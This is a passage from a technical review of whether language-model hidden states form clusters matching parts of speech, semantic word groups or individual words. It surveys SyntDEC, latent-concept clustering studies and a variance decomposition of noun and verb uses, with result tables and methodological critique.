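Next, the method computes a sharper set of weights to serve as a target:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij}^2 / n_j}{\sum_{j'} q_{ij'}^2 / n_{j'}} \qquad n_j = \sum_i q_{ij}$$

Squaring increases the larger weights relative to the smaller ones. Dividing by $n_j$, the total weight of the cluster, lowers the weights for large clusters relative to small ones. If the two clusters in the example are equally large, the token's target weights are 0.86 and 0.14, and training pulls it towards the first centroid. If the first cluster is three times as large as the second, the targets are 0.68 and 0.32, and training pushes it slightly away. SyntDEC therefore mildly favours even cluster sizes, though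 it doesn't enforce them as Sinkhorn normalisation does in Focus.

Gradient descent adjusts both the compression and the centroids to bring the weights closer to their targets. It does this by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$L_{KL} = \sum_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

As the weights change, so do the targets, and the process repeats.

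There is an easy way to cheat this loss. If the network compresses every token to the same point, all tokens have the same weights $q_j$. Then $n_j$ is the number of tokens times $q_j$, the target works out to exactly $q_j$, and the loss is zero wherever the centroids are. Gupta and colleagues found that training did tend to put everything in one cluster, so they kept the reconstruction loss:

$$L_{total} = L_{KL} + \lambda L_{rec}$$

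They used $\lambda$ = 5. A network that compresses every token to the same point can reconstruct only one vector for all of them, which makes $L_{rec}$ very large.

### Results with 45 and 12 tags

The first results are for multilingual BERT on *Wall Street Journal* text with 45 Penn tags, averaged over ten runs. The last row gives results for a specialised 2018 model by He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, which combines word vectors based on short contexts with a model of tag sequences.

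| Method | Purity | V-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked autoencoder only | 75.3% | 0.699 |
| SyntDEC | 77.6% | 0.725 |
| SyntDEC with word endings | 79.5% | 0.739 |
| Specialised model of 2018 | 80.8% | 0.741 |

Plain k-means scored 72.4%, so SyntDEC gained about five points. More than half of that gain came from compression, before the method began tightening the clusters. Going by the rectangle example, this suggests that word class was already one of the larger patterns in these vectors and needed only a little bringing out, which partly supports the first reading.

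The version with word endings adds a separate vector for the last three letters of each word. Endings such as "-ing" are good clues to word class, and two earlier systems lost nearly 14 points without such features, while SyntDEC lost about two. Gupta and colleagues reasonably take SyntDEC's smaller loss as a sign that BERT's hidden states already represent some of the same information.

SyntDEC was better than k-means at separating singular from plural nouns and at grouping numerals and personal pronouns. It still confused the Penn tags for different verb forms. Some of these forms are hard for any method to tell apart, since "walked" can be a past tense or a past participle depending on the sentence.

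With the 12 broader tags of an earlier universal tag set, SyntDEC's purity averaged 75.7% over ten languages, compared with 70.9% for the stacked autoencoder alone and 71.4% for the best previous system. Scores ranged from 68.8% for Swedish to 84.7% for Japanese. English scored 76.5%, slightly below its score with 45 tags. Merging tags can't lower the purity of a fixed clustering, but SyntDEC also had fewer clusters here, 12 instead of 45.

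One-to-one accuracy on the English 12-tag text rose from 54.4% for k-means to 65.9%. The paper describes this as a gain of "more than 20%", which is correct only in relative terms, since the absolute gain is 11.5 percentage points. It is still the strongest result for this view, because one-to-one accuracy, unlike purity, gives credit for only one cluster when a class is split among several. Even so, about a third of the tokens were outside the cluster matched to their tag.

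A simple method that uses labelled data does far better than any of these systems. Zhou, Zhang and Bansal (2022), in *Masked Part-Of-Speech Model*, calculate that giving every word type its most common tag would be 94.6% accurate on the 45-tag data. Many of SyntDEC's errors must therefore be on words that this method would tag correctly, so they can't all be subtle cases that depend on context.

### Where labelled probes and clusters disagree

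Gupta and colleagues also ran SyntDEC on each layer separately. They used the tags to pick the best result within each run, so these scores are slightly inflated. Layer 0 is a token's vector before BERT adds information from other tokens.

| Layer | Purity, multilingual BERT | Purity, English BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 60.5% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| 6 | 77.5% | 73.9% |
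| 9 | 73.9% | 73.0% |
| 11 | 74.5% | 61.5% |
| 12 | 71.9% | 67.2% |

The clusters match the tags best in the middle layers and less well towards the top, especially in English BERT. Probes trained on labelled data still do well in the upper layers. The two methods use different scores, so the size of the gap between them means little. Word class can still be read from the upper layers, but the different trends suggest that it accounts for less of the distance between vectors there. The combination part that Houghton and colleagues measured grows across layers, which may partly explain this.

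Layer 5 of multilingual BERT, used alone, did better than the average of all layers, which scored 77.8% under the same conditions. But someone without tags would not know to choose layer 5.

Another comparison adds the layers one at a time from the bottom and records how much each one, $l$, improves the score, $\Delta^{(l)}$. The average layer number, weighted by improvement, is

$$E = \frac{\sum_l l\,\Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_l \Delta^{(l)}}$$

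With labels, this was 1.7 for English BERT and 1.8 for multilingual BERT. Without labels, it was 3.6 and 5.2. So the first couple of layers provide most of the information a probe uses, while later layers continue to improve clustering.

Some of the gap between probes and clusters comes from information that the labels supply, rather than word-class information that a better clustering algorithm could find. Bondielli and colleagues trained probes on LLaMA-3-8B with the 17 Universal Dependencies tags. Accuracy was 92% at layer 30, close to the top of the model, and 88% at the embedding layer, where every occurrence of a word piece has the same vector. At the embedding layer, a probe can do well by learning from the labels that "of" is an adposition and "dog" is a noun. The probe was not only memorising, since the control with a random tag for each word reached just 54%. A clustering algorithm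 has to work out from the vectors alone that "of" belongs with "under", so a probe would have an advantage even if the vectors contained no hidden classes.

### Clusters learned on English

Multilingual BERT processes many languages with one set of weights, so Gupta and colleagues could learn clusters from English text and assign tokens from other languages to them. Purity averaged 73.9% over the ten languages, including English. For the other nine, the average was about 73.6%, compared with 75.6% when SyntDEC learned the clusters from each language's own text.

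| Language | Clusters from its own text | Clusters from English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81.5% | 71.9% |
| French | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| Italian | 71.7% | 73.5% |
| Portuguese | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| Korean | 69.7% | 67.5% |
| Japanese | 84.7% | 80.3% |

German lost almost ten points with English clusters, while French and Italian did slightly better. Japanese lost only about four, although it has a very different grammar and hardly any words in common with English. If the clusters depended only on particular English words, they should have been nearly useless for Japanese.

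There are two reasons for caution. First, to compute purity, researchers label each cluster with its most common tag. If they did this separately for each language, as the usual formula implies, a cluster could contain mostly nouns in English and mostly verbs in Japanese, and the mismatch would not lower its score. Keeping the English labels for every language would be a stricter test. Second, multilingual BERT may place translations near each other. A cluster containing "in" and "on" could then include their German equivalents because of what those words mean. This would still be useful generalisation, but it could occur even if the clusters only grouped particular words with their translations.

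### Does the transformation create the clusters?

The clustering loss rewards tight clusters whatever they contain. If k-means started SyntDEC with groups based on topic, the loss would favor tightening those. Gupta and colleagues' plots show more compact groups after training, but the loss is designed to produce compact groups, so their compactness is not evidence that they match word classes.

Predicting clusters from the vectors used to form them isn't evidence that the clusters match linguistic classes. *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (2025) demonstrates this with Pythia, a small decoder. The experiment used k-means to split sentences of the same type into two groups with no real linguistic difference, then trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. High accuracy would show only that the classifier had rediscovered the k-means split, not that Pythia distinguishes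 two constructions.

SyntDEC avoids this problem because it is scored against tags that people assigned independently. Tightening a cluster without changing its members doesn't affect purity. Purity rises only if training moves tokens between clusters so that they match the tags better, and training doesn't use the tags. Gupta and colleagues call their method "arguably less biased" than a labelled probe because it doesn't learn from labels.

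That seems right, partly because plain SyntDEC computes each compressed vector from one token's hidden states alone. It can rearrange the information in them, but it can't add information about the token's tag. This doesn't apply to the version with word endings, because the ending vectors come from a separate model, fastText. The 79.5% is therefore a score for BERT and fastText together, and 77.6% is the better figure for BERT's hidden states.

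Labels did affect the results in less obvious ways. Gupta and colleagues chose their settings using the English 45-tag task. They also tried endings of one, two and three letters, which scored 77.9%, 77.4% and 79.5%, so the result they highlight is the best of three. They reused the English settings for the other nine languages, so those results are better evidence that the method works without tuning on tags.

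Their experiments on sorting phrases into types, such as noun phrases and verb phrases, show how much a researcher's choice of input can matter. When they averaged each phrase's word vectors, purity was 48.6% with k-means and 49.8% with SyntDEC. When they instead joined the vectors of the first and last words, purity reached 76.6% with the stacked autoencoder alone and 79.6% with SyntDEC. Changing the input improved purity nine or ten times as much as adding the clustering loss did. Researchers need labels to find out which input works better, even though neither involves training on labels.

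Gupta and colleagues also assume that the number of classes is known and set the number of clusters to match. This gives the method the right number of groups but not the boundaries between them. It also helps with one-to-one accuracy, which penalises surplus clusters.

Using the right number of clusters doesn't guarantee the right classes, however. Drozdov, Verga and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Labeled Parsing with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders*, clustered phrase vectors from a different network and also set k to the number of phrase types. In the run they examined, 25 clusters covered only six types. Nine were mostly noun phrases, five were verb phrases, and five were clauses. The verb phrases had split partly by tense, and one noun cluster was mostly expressions of time. Cardenas and colleagues had a similar problem with words when they used one cluster per tag. So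 knowing the number of tags probably explains only a modest part of SyntDEC's success, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test other numbers.

### Later work

No one seems to have rerun SyntDEC on a recent decoder. The closest follow-up is the 2022 model by Zhou and colleagues, which learns tags by hiding some of them and reconstructing the corresponding words from the surrounding tags. Adding multilingual BERT's vectors raised its average purity over the same ten languages from about 70.2% to 72.5%. Both figures come from the runs with the highest purity, yet the higher one is still below SyntDEC's 75.7%. Zhou and colleagues point out that many earlier papers used different or unspecified rules for choosing which run to report, which makes small differences between systems hard to interpret.

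Researchers still reduce the vectors before clustering them. *Zero-Shot Morphological Discovery in Low-Resource Bantu Languages* (2026) combines this reduction with transfer from a related language to find noun classes in Giriama. Noun classes are closer to grammatical genders than to parts of speech. Prefixes mark them, so a model that processes individual letters could find many of them from spelling.

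Training a model to bring out the relevant distinctions also helps with word senses, but not always. In the comparison reported by *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026), the best overall combination used a version of BERT fine-tuned on Wiktionary, but for adjectives, putting all uses of a word in one cluster worked better.

LLaMA-3-8B provides some evidence about layers in a decoder. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) appears to describe the same experiment on *Emma* as Wu and colleagues, and adds that activity correlated with tags peaks in the earlier layers and persists in the later ones. Commas and adjectives activate similar patterns in the early layers and different ones in the later layers. The early peak is broadly consistent with the decline in purity that Gupta and colleagues found towards the top of BERT, though correlation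 with individual patterns is a different measure.

The best recent support for this reading comes from Bondielli and colleagues' study of sparse autoencoder features at layer 30 of the same model. From about 130,000 features active in their text, they selected 498 that helped to identify parts of speech. A classifier using only those 498 was about as accurate as one using all the features, at 87–89%. With randomly chosen features instead, accuracy fell to about 24%. A very small part of the representation therefore contains nearly all the information a classifier needs, and a distance computed over all the features could easily obscure it.

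However, the features selected for one tag often fired on tokens with other tags, and 12% of the 498 were selected for two or more tags. Bondielli and colleagues also used labels to find the features. A proper test of this reading in a decoder would involve finding such a subset without labels, clustering the tokens using only that subset, and comparing the result with k-means on the full hidden states.

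## The view that clusters are mainly groups of particular words

On this view, hidden states group mainly into sets of interchangeable words, such as months, surnames and sums of money. "January", "February" and "March" can replace one another in most sentences, but "February" and "kettle" rarely can, although both are nouns. Such a set usually contains one part of speech, because interchangeable words have to fit the same grammatical position, but its members have much more in common than their part of speech.

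Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, trained a six-layer version of BERT on Wikipedia to fill in masked tokens, then linked two tokens whenever the model often predicted each in place of the other. One group of linked tokens contained the twelve months, another the numbers below 25, and another mostly Russian names. The largest group had 140 members, and about 20,000 tokens had no links. These groups illustrate the view because they are far smaller than a class such as nouns, but they come from wrong predictions, not hidden states.

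### Latent concepts in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, looked for groups like these in the hidden states themselves. They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. Their version, Ward's method, picks the merger that adds least to the k-means objective $J$. Merging clusters $A$ and $B$, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members, adds

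$$\Delta J = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

For the one-dimensional vectors 0, 2, 10 and 12, merging 0 with 2 adds 2 to the total squared distance between vectors and their cluster means, and so does merging 10 with 12. Merging the two pairs would then add 100. Ward's method and k-means are both designed to keep this total small, but k-means can later move a vector to another cluster, while Ward's method, like other agglomerative clustering, never undoes a merger.

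The method compares every pair of vectors, which takes about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors. Dalvi and colleagues had five million tokens of news text, so they cut the sample to about 210,000 by dropping closed-class words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times. They stopped merging clusters when 1,000 remained.

With this selection, no cluster of determiners or prepositions could appear. An average cluster has 210 tokens, and no word type contributes more than ten, so it must contain at least 21 different words. The study therefore can't test whether "the" forms its own cluster. It tests a broader version of the third reading, in which clusters are sets of related words.

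Three annotators examined 279 clusters from BERT's last layer and found 243 of them meaningful. Of the 174 labels they produced, 152 describe meaning and only ten describe word form or part of speech. This ratio is inflated because the annotators were instructed to consider meaning first. The clusters with several labels are better evidence. One consists of ages ending in "-year-old", which share a hyphen, an ending, a topic and a part of speech. Another contains German surnames, which are all capitalised proper nouns. "Adjective" is a correct label for the first cluster, but it doesn't explain why the cluster excludes other adjectives, such as "happy".

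The researchers then automatically compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories. They counted a cluster as matching a category if at least 90% of the cluster's tokens belonged to that category. 30% of the clusters matched a Penn part-of-speech tag and 23% matched a pattern of capitalisation. No other type of category matched more than 10%. When the researchers merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of clusters matching a part of speech rose to 50%.

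The 30% of clusters that match a part of speech and the 23% that match a capitalisation pattern probably overlap a lot. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) used much the same method and found that over 98% of the clusters matching a capitalisation pattern were named entities. It also notes that a sample of words occurring two to ten times contains many proper nouns. If most of the 229 capitalised clusters in the first study are names too, proper nouns could account for up to three-quarters of its 297 part-of-speech matches.

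### What a 90% match measures

A match rate of 30% and the 72% purity that Gupta and colleagues reported for k-means measure different things. Purity counts tokens, while the match rate counts only clusters that are nearly uniform, so a cluster that is 89% nouns doesn't count as a match.

Match rate and purity can differ widely, as they do in the invented sample of 100 tokens. Its four clusters are 83% nouns, 75% nouns, 100% verbs, and half determiners and half punctuation. Only the verb cluster passes the 90% test, so the match rate is 25%, while purity is 75%. Giving determiners and punctuation a single tag raises the match rate to 50% and purity to 90%.

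If all of Dalvi and colleagues' clusters were the same size, a match rate of 30% would be compatible with any purity from about 30% to 93%, depending on how mixed the other 70% of clusters are. High purity is also easier to reach with 1,000 clusters than with 45. So we can't conclude from the 30% match rate that BERT's clusters match parts of speech less well than those of Gupta and colleagues.

Clusters of this size are unlikely to match a tag by chance, since 210 tokens drawn at random would almost never be 90% one tag. Chance matches are more likely in tiny clusters. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster containing only "good" and "great", which counts as an adjective match. They chose 1,000 clusters by judgement after automatic methods for setting the number failed.

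The match rate also does not measure recall. A hundred clusters of surnames would count as a hundred matches for the proper noun tag, even if no cluster matched verbs or adverbs.

### Changes from layer to layer

Sajjad and colleagues applied the method to every layer of seven models, including BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and multilingual models. They used about 25,000 word types with ten tokens of each, so very frequent words had no more influence than others. The ranges below cover the seven models, with each model's figure averaged over its layers.

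| Category | Clusters that match | Where matches are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Shared string of letters | up to 48% | lower layers |
| Suffix | 1–25% | lower layers |
| WordNet, a dictionary of word meanings | 11–21% | lower layers |
| LIWC, a list of psychological and social word categories | 5–16% | lower layers |
| Capitalisation | 7–11% | higher layers |
| Penn part-of-speech tag | 13–26% | higher layers |
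| Semantic tag that depends on context | 7–16% | higher layers |

On average, no more than about a quarter of the clusters in any of these models match a fine-grained part-of-speech tag. Spelling explains many clusters in the lower layers, especially in multilingual models, whose tokenizers break words into short pieces. The change across layers is consistent with a model starting from the word itself and then adding information from the sentence.

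Part of this pattern comes from the categories, however. WordNet and LIWC give a word the same labels in every sentence, so their labels should match clusters best in the lowest layer, which has no context yet. Part-of-speech tags should match better once context is available. A drop in WordNet matches in higher layers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that clusters there reflect meaning less.

WordNet's categories also combine meaning with part of speech, as in "noun.artifact" and "verb.cognition". A cluster that matches one of them is usually a group of nouns or verbs too, so these matches shouldn't be counted as evidence against clustering by part of speech.

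### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), a later paper by Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, reports much higher figures. In the last layer, 87% of clusters match a part-of-speech tag in BERT, 83% in RoBERTa and 86% in its multilingual version, XLM-RoBERTa. They too used agglomerative clustering and a 90% threshold, but with 600 clusters.

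Yu and colleagues, however, had fine-tuned all three models to predict part-of-speech tags. Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on a narrower task, in this case with the Penn Treebank's labels. This adjusts the last layer to make the tags easy to separate, which draws tokens with the same tag together. Clustering that layer then largely recovers the labels used in fine-tuning. The researchers use the figures sensibly, to check that their clustering step finds groups they had good reason to expect, but the figures aren't evidence that pretraining alone produces such groups.

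Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, compared pretrained and fine-tuned models, using 600 clusters and a stricter matching threshold of 95%. In pretrained BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part-of-speech tag. After fine-tuning for tagging, the figure reached about 84%. After fine-tuning to classify film reviews as positive or negative, it fell below 5% in the final layers, but many matches in the lower and middle layers remained.

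The last layer's clusters depend heavily on the most recent training task, so anyone citing a high match rate should name that task. The relevant match rates for this view are those of pretrained models. For BERT, they range from 13% to 30%, depending on the sample, the layers and the threshold.

### k-means and agglomerative clustering

Agglomerative clustering might itself favour small groups of related words. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared it with k-means and the leaders algorithm. The leaders algorithm goes through the vectors once, attaches each one to an earlier vector if they are close enough, and replaces each group with a single point. Agglomerative clustering then merges these points.

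They ran the comparison on BERT fine-tuned for tagging, because its clusters have a known target. The results below are for the last layer, with 600 clusters and a 95% threshold. A tag counts as covered if at least one cluster matches it.

| Algorithm | Tokens clustered | Clusters that match a tag | Tags covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| k-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
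| Leaders | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% |
| k-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |

On the same tokens, k-means scored 12 points higher than agglomerative clustering, which produced more small clusters. k-means also needed only about 14 gigabytes for the full data, while agglomerative clustering needed 450 gigabytes for about a quarter of the data. Earlier studies are therefore unlikely to have found word classes only because they used an unusually favourable algorithm. But this ranking comes from a model that had learned the tags, and it might differ in a pretrained model, where the groups may have less regular shapes. Dalvi and colleagues found that assigning new tokens to the nearest cluster mean, as k-means does, worked poorly for their clusters.

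The 47.8% is also hard to reconcile with the 84% that Durrani and colleagues found, because both studies applied agglomerative clustering to BERT fine-tuned for tagging, with the same number of clusters and threshold. It is unclear why the results differ, though the choice of tokens may be part of the reason. Small differences between match rates from separate papers therefore mean little.

Hawasly and colleagues also ran k-means on Llama-2-7B, a decoder they had not fine-tuned for tagging. At layer 20, 27.5% of the clusters matched a tag, close to the pretrained BERT figures. These clusters covered 55.6% of the tags, or 25 tags if the tag set has 45. When the researchers dropped words that occurred fewer than five times or more than 1,000 times, the match rate fell to 22.2% and coverage fell to 28.9%, or about 13 tags.

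Filtering out frequent words removes most closed-class tokens, which probably explains much of the loss. Dalvi and colleagues filtered more strictly, so their results may well understate how often clusters match word classes in ordinary text. Hawasly and colleagues counted only clusters with more than five word types. That rule excludes a cluster made up entirely of "the", but it also prevents any cluster from matching the tags for the comma, "to" or the possessive ending, because those tags have too few forms.

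### Newer models

Most of this evidence is from 2022 to 2024 and concerns models that are small by current standards. More recent studies include larger decoders but tend not to measure how well clusters match parts of speech.

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, by Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), is an example. Its method trains a fixed number of vectors, each defining a cluster, so that a network can reconstruct each hidden state from the nearest vector. The researchers tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-3B with film reviews, toxic comments and news topics. They removed a cluster's direction from the hidden state used to produce an answer and measured how much the model's confidence changed. For Llama on film reviews, the change was 0.060 with the new method, 0.041 with agglomerative clusters and 0.023 with k-means. K-means also came last for Llama on the other two datasets, so its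 advantage in the tagging experiment doesn't hold for every purpose. These scores don't measure whether the clusters are word classes.

*From Associations to Activations* (2026) gives evidence that meaning organises hidden states within a single part of speech. The study gave eight instruction-tuned models word-association tasks with 5,000 nouns and compared their answers with the similarity of the nouns' hidden states. The two were related, and the models' choices helped predict similarity for nouns left out of the fitting. Since all the words are nouns, differences in part of speech can't explain this relationship. The result shows that fine clusters have plenty of semantic structure to follow, but not that this structure is larger than the difference between nouns and verbs.

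In models of program code, one cluster can fit several descriptions at once. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) ran k-means with 350 clusters on CodeBERT, a pretrained model for code. At a 90% threshold, 328 clusters matched a syntactic label from a code parser. About a third of the clusters also matched a shared prefix, and a similar proportion matched a shared suffix, as with the variable names "tab1", "sum1" and "ans1". The 328 clusters covered only half of the labels, so many of them must subdivide the same few categories. Code has stricter syntax than English, so the high match rate is weak evidence about English text.

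### Whether fine groups fit inside word classes

Semantic groups can be subdivisions of parts of speech. German surnames are nouns, and a hundred clusters of different kinds of noun could together make up most of the noun class. The first-level noun cluster in Qwen2.5, which divided into physical and social nouns, has this structure. If this structure is common, the first and third readings could both be right, the first for a few large clusters and the third for many small ones.

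Dalvi and colleagues provide some support. In their tree, a cluster of decimal numbers used as percentages and a cluster of decimal numbers used for money were siblings, meaning that the next merger joined them. The two clusters were separated by meaning but belonged to a larger group of numbers. Dalvi and colleagues also describe a cluster of singular and plural nouns for food and plants. It matches neither the singular-noun tag nor the plural-noun tag, but it matches "noun" once those tags are merged. In such cases, singular and plural nouns with related meanings are grouped together, but nouns are still separated from verbs.

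Coarse tags raised the match rate in all seven models that Sajjad and colleagues tested, from 13–26% to 39–53%. Some of this rise is automatic, just as merging tags automatically raises purity. Comparing the real coarse tags with random mergers of the same number of tags would show how much of the rise reflects grammar.

Features found by sparse autoencoders suggest that models make an even broader division, between content words and function words. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features that are active on a large share of tokens. Single parts of speech mostly predicted their activity poorly, although nouns did better than verbs. Combining nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words" worked better, with a score of about 0.8 for many features in early layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, function words are also much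 more frequent than content words, so the features may partly track frequency.

Other clusters span more than one word class. Sajjad and colleagues found one that mixes places with the related adjectives, and Yu and colleagues describe one with both "Sweden" and "Swedish", even though fine-tuning had trained that model to distinguish nouns from adjectives. About half of the clusters in the pretrained models fail to match even a coarse part of speech at the 90% level. Some of those may be 85% nouns, which would hardly count against the idea that clusters follow coarse parts of speech, but the match rates don't show how many.

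Using fewer clusters doesn't guarantee that they will match parts of speech either. When *The Expert Strikes Back* divided OLMoE's output embeddings into only ten clusters, one contained fragments such as "analys" and "correl" together with the complete verbs "walked" and "argued". Hidden states could cluster differently from these fixed vectors. In an agglomerative tree, though, a mixed cluster stays mixed at every higher level. Once "Sweden" and "Swedish" have merged, later mergers can't separate the noun from the adjective.

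## Does a cluster follow the word or its use in the sentence?

A cluster containing "the", "a" and "this" could form in two ways. The model may give determiners similar hidden states because they play similar roles in their sentences. Or each word may have a typical vector that changes little between sentences and happens to lie near those of the other two. Almost every token of "the" is a determiner, so the cluster would be pure either way. The same is true of most closed-class words and punctuation, so their clusters are weak evidence that hidden states group by use.

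Words such as "walk" can show whether clusters follow the word or its use. Clusters follow the word if noun and verb uses of "walk" land together, and the use if the noun uses land with other nouns and the verb uses with other verbs. English suits this test well. *Implementation and evaluation of a German HMM for POS disambiguation* compares ambiguous words in three languages and finds that those in English and French often belong to two major classes, such as noun and verb, while the choice for German words is mostly between subtypes of one class.

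### How far the word alone goes

A tagger that ignored the sentence and gave each word its most frequent tag labeled 90% of words correctly in a 1993 result by Charniak and colleagues, cited in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing* (Manning and Schütze, 1999). The lecture slides *l7 POS intro* give the same baseline, with unknown words tagged as nouns, and about 97% for good taggers. Zhou and colleagues calculate a higher figure for the 45 Penn tags, 94.6%, presumably because they take each word's most common tag from the same text they score, so no word is unknown. Their equivalent ceiling for the ten-language treebanks averages 95.4%.

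Most word types have only one tag. In the *Wall Street Journal* lexicon described in *MBT*, 7,464 of 57,962 word types (13%) have more than one, but these include very common words and account for 76% of tokens. *A Flexible POS tagger Using an Automatically Acquired Language Model* reports that only 36.4% of tokens are ambiguous in text from the same newspaper. The entries for the 200 most frequent words in its lexicon had been checked by hand and tags that came from annotation errors deleted. This probably explains most of the difference, because a single mistaken tag on "the" makes every token of "the" count as ambiguous.

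Ambiguous words also tend to favour one tag. In the *MBT* lexicon, "once" is an adverb 330 times and a preposition or conjunction 77 times, so always choosing "adverb" is right 81% of the time. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for ambiguous words in general. If the most-frequent-tag method gets 5.4% of all tokens wrong, and all the errors fall on the 36.4% that are ambiguous, it gets about 85% of the ambiguous tokens right.

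An unsupervised method can therefore put every token of a word in one cluster and lose very little purity. Brown clustering does this. Cardenas and colleagues compared it with a hidden Markov model, which can tag the same word differently in different sentences. With 500 clusters or states, Brown clustering had a purity of 81.4% on English and the hidden Markov model 77.1%. Brown clustering also had higher purity in the other five languages they tested, by more than ten points in Swahili. Keeping each word in a single cluster doesn't guarantee high purity, though, since k-means on fixed word vectors also does this and reached only 63.0% on English.

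With SyntDEC, which compresses BERT's vectors before clustering them, purity on multilingual BERT rose from 66.9% at layer 0, before the model mixes in other words, to 79.2% at layer 5. More than half of that gain comes from grouping ordinary uses of different words better, rather than from separating uses of one word, such as the noun and verb "walk". Only about 5.4% of tokens carry a tag other than their word's usual one. Even if layer 5 gets all of those right, at least 73.8% of all tokens must be correct and carry their word's usual tag, about seven points above the maximum of 66.9% at layer 0. Context helps group different words too, but that isn't evidence that clusters separate two uses of one word.

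### Word vectors that ignore the sentence

A static word embedding is a table with one fixed vector per word, learned from the words that tend to appear nearby. Such a table shows what a model could represent from word identity alone. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained these tables on about 2.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. One version had a single vector for "run". Another had separate vectors for the noun and the verb, because an automatic tagger had first labelled each word's part of speech.

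The researchers compared the similarity of the vectors with human ratings of how similar pairs of words are in meaning. With 300 numbers per vector and only adjacent words as context, the correlation for 3,500 pairs of verbs was 0.341 using one vector per word and 0.371 using a separate vector for each use. For the main set of noun pairs, separating the uses changed the correlation by at most 0.007 at any vector size. So a single vector per word loses fairly little, at least for judging similarity of meaning.

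Some of the improvement for verbs comes from something other than separating uses. Xue and colleagues also looked at the least ambiguous third of the verb pairs, in which both words are verbs at least 86% of the time. With 100 numbers per vector, these pairs improved by 0.027, compared with 0.033 for all pairs. These words are rarely used as nouns, so much of the benefit must have another source. One likely source is the tags on neighbouring words, which also gave the training procedure information about the kind of context each verb appears in.

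Words of one class also vary in partly distinct directions. Xue and colleagues took the 100 directions in which each class varies most and measured how much these sets overlap, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap and two random sets would score a third. Two random halves of the same class scored 0.55–0.65, and two different classes scored 0.22–0.50. Verbs, adjectives and adverbs were the hardest to tell apart this way. But the measurement used the table trained on tagged text, so the labels may have helped create the distinct directions.

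### Separating the word from the class

Static vectors can't show what a transformer does with "walk" in a particular sentence. Houghton and colleagues designed their decomposition, introduced earlier, to show this. Its four parts are the grand mean, the word part, the class part and the combination part, which they call the interaction.

An invented example with two words and two-dimensional vectors shows how it works:

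| | Noun | Verb | Mean of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "walk" | (10, 5) | (8, 1) | (9, 3) |
| "play" | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Mean of the class | (5, 4) | (5, 2) | (5, 3) |

The grand mean is (5, 3). The mean for "walk" is (9, 3), so its word part is (4, 0), and the word part for "play" is (−4, 0). The noun mean is (5, 4), so the noun part is (0, 1), and the verb part is (0, −1). The grand mean, word part and class part add up to a prediction of (9, 4) for "walk" as a noun. The actual vector is (10, 5), so the combination part is (1, 1). In each of the other three cells, it is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

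The size of each part is its squared length. Here that is 16 for the word, 1 for the class and 2 for the combination, or 84%, 5% and 11% of the total. With two clusters, k-means groups these four vectors by word, which gives $J$ = 12, whereas grouping them by class would give $J$ = 72.

In practice, each average comes from a limited number of tokens, and sampling error would make the combination part look larger than it is. Houghton and colleagues therefore split each word's tokens into two halves, compute the parts separately in each, and take the dot product of the two estimates. Errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average, while a real effect appears in both. In tests on artificial vectors with known parts, the method recovered the sizes of the parts almost exactly.

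### 78 words used as both noun and verb

For the main experiment, Houghton and colleagues combined six English treebanks with about 706,000 tokens. They kept the 78 word forms that occur at least ten times each as a noun and as a verb. A typical form had 18 tokens in each class. "Walk" and "walking" counted as separate forms, because a model could distinguish them by spelling without using the sentence.

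The researchers took hidden states from six decoders. Three are Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile. The other three are OPT-BabyLM models of matching widths, trained on about twenty passes through a 100-million-word collection of language that a child might encounter. Before the analysis, the researchers rescaled every coordinate to the same spread.

At the deepest layer, the word part made up 66–85% of the structure in the averages, the combination part 10–24%, and the class part 5–10%. (The paper's text gives 4–8% for the class part, but its tables show that this range belongs to a second experiment, on nouns as subjects and objects.) The combination part was almost absent at layer 0 and grew with depth, as one would expect if the model needs context to work out how a word is being used.

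These shares leave out differences between individual tokens of the same word in the same class. Including them gives a better idea of what k-means works with:

| Model | Word | Class | Combination | Specific context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-BabyLM 125M | 36.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| OPT-BabyLM 350M | 31.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 61.6% |
| OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 25.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 69.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 22.4% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 67.6% |
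| Pythia 410M | 20.3% | 3.0% | 7.6% | 69.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18.8% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 72.0% |

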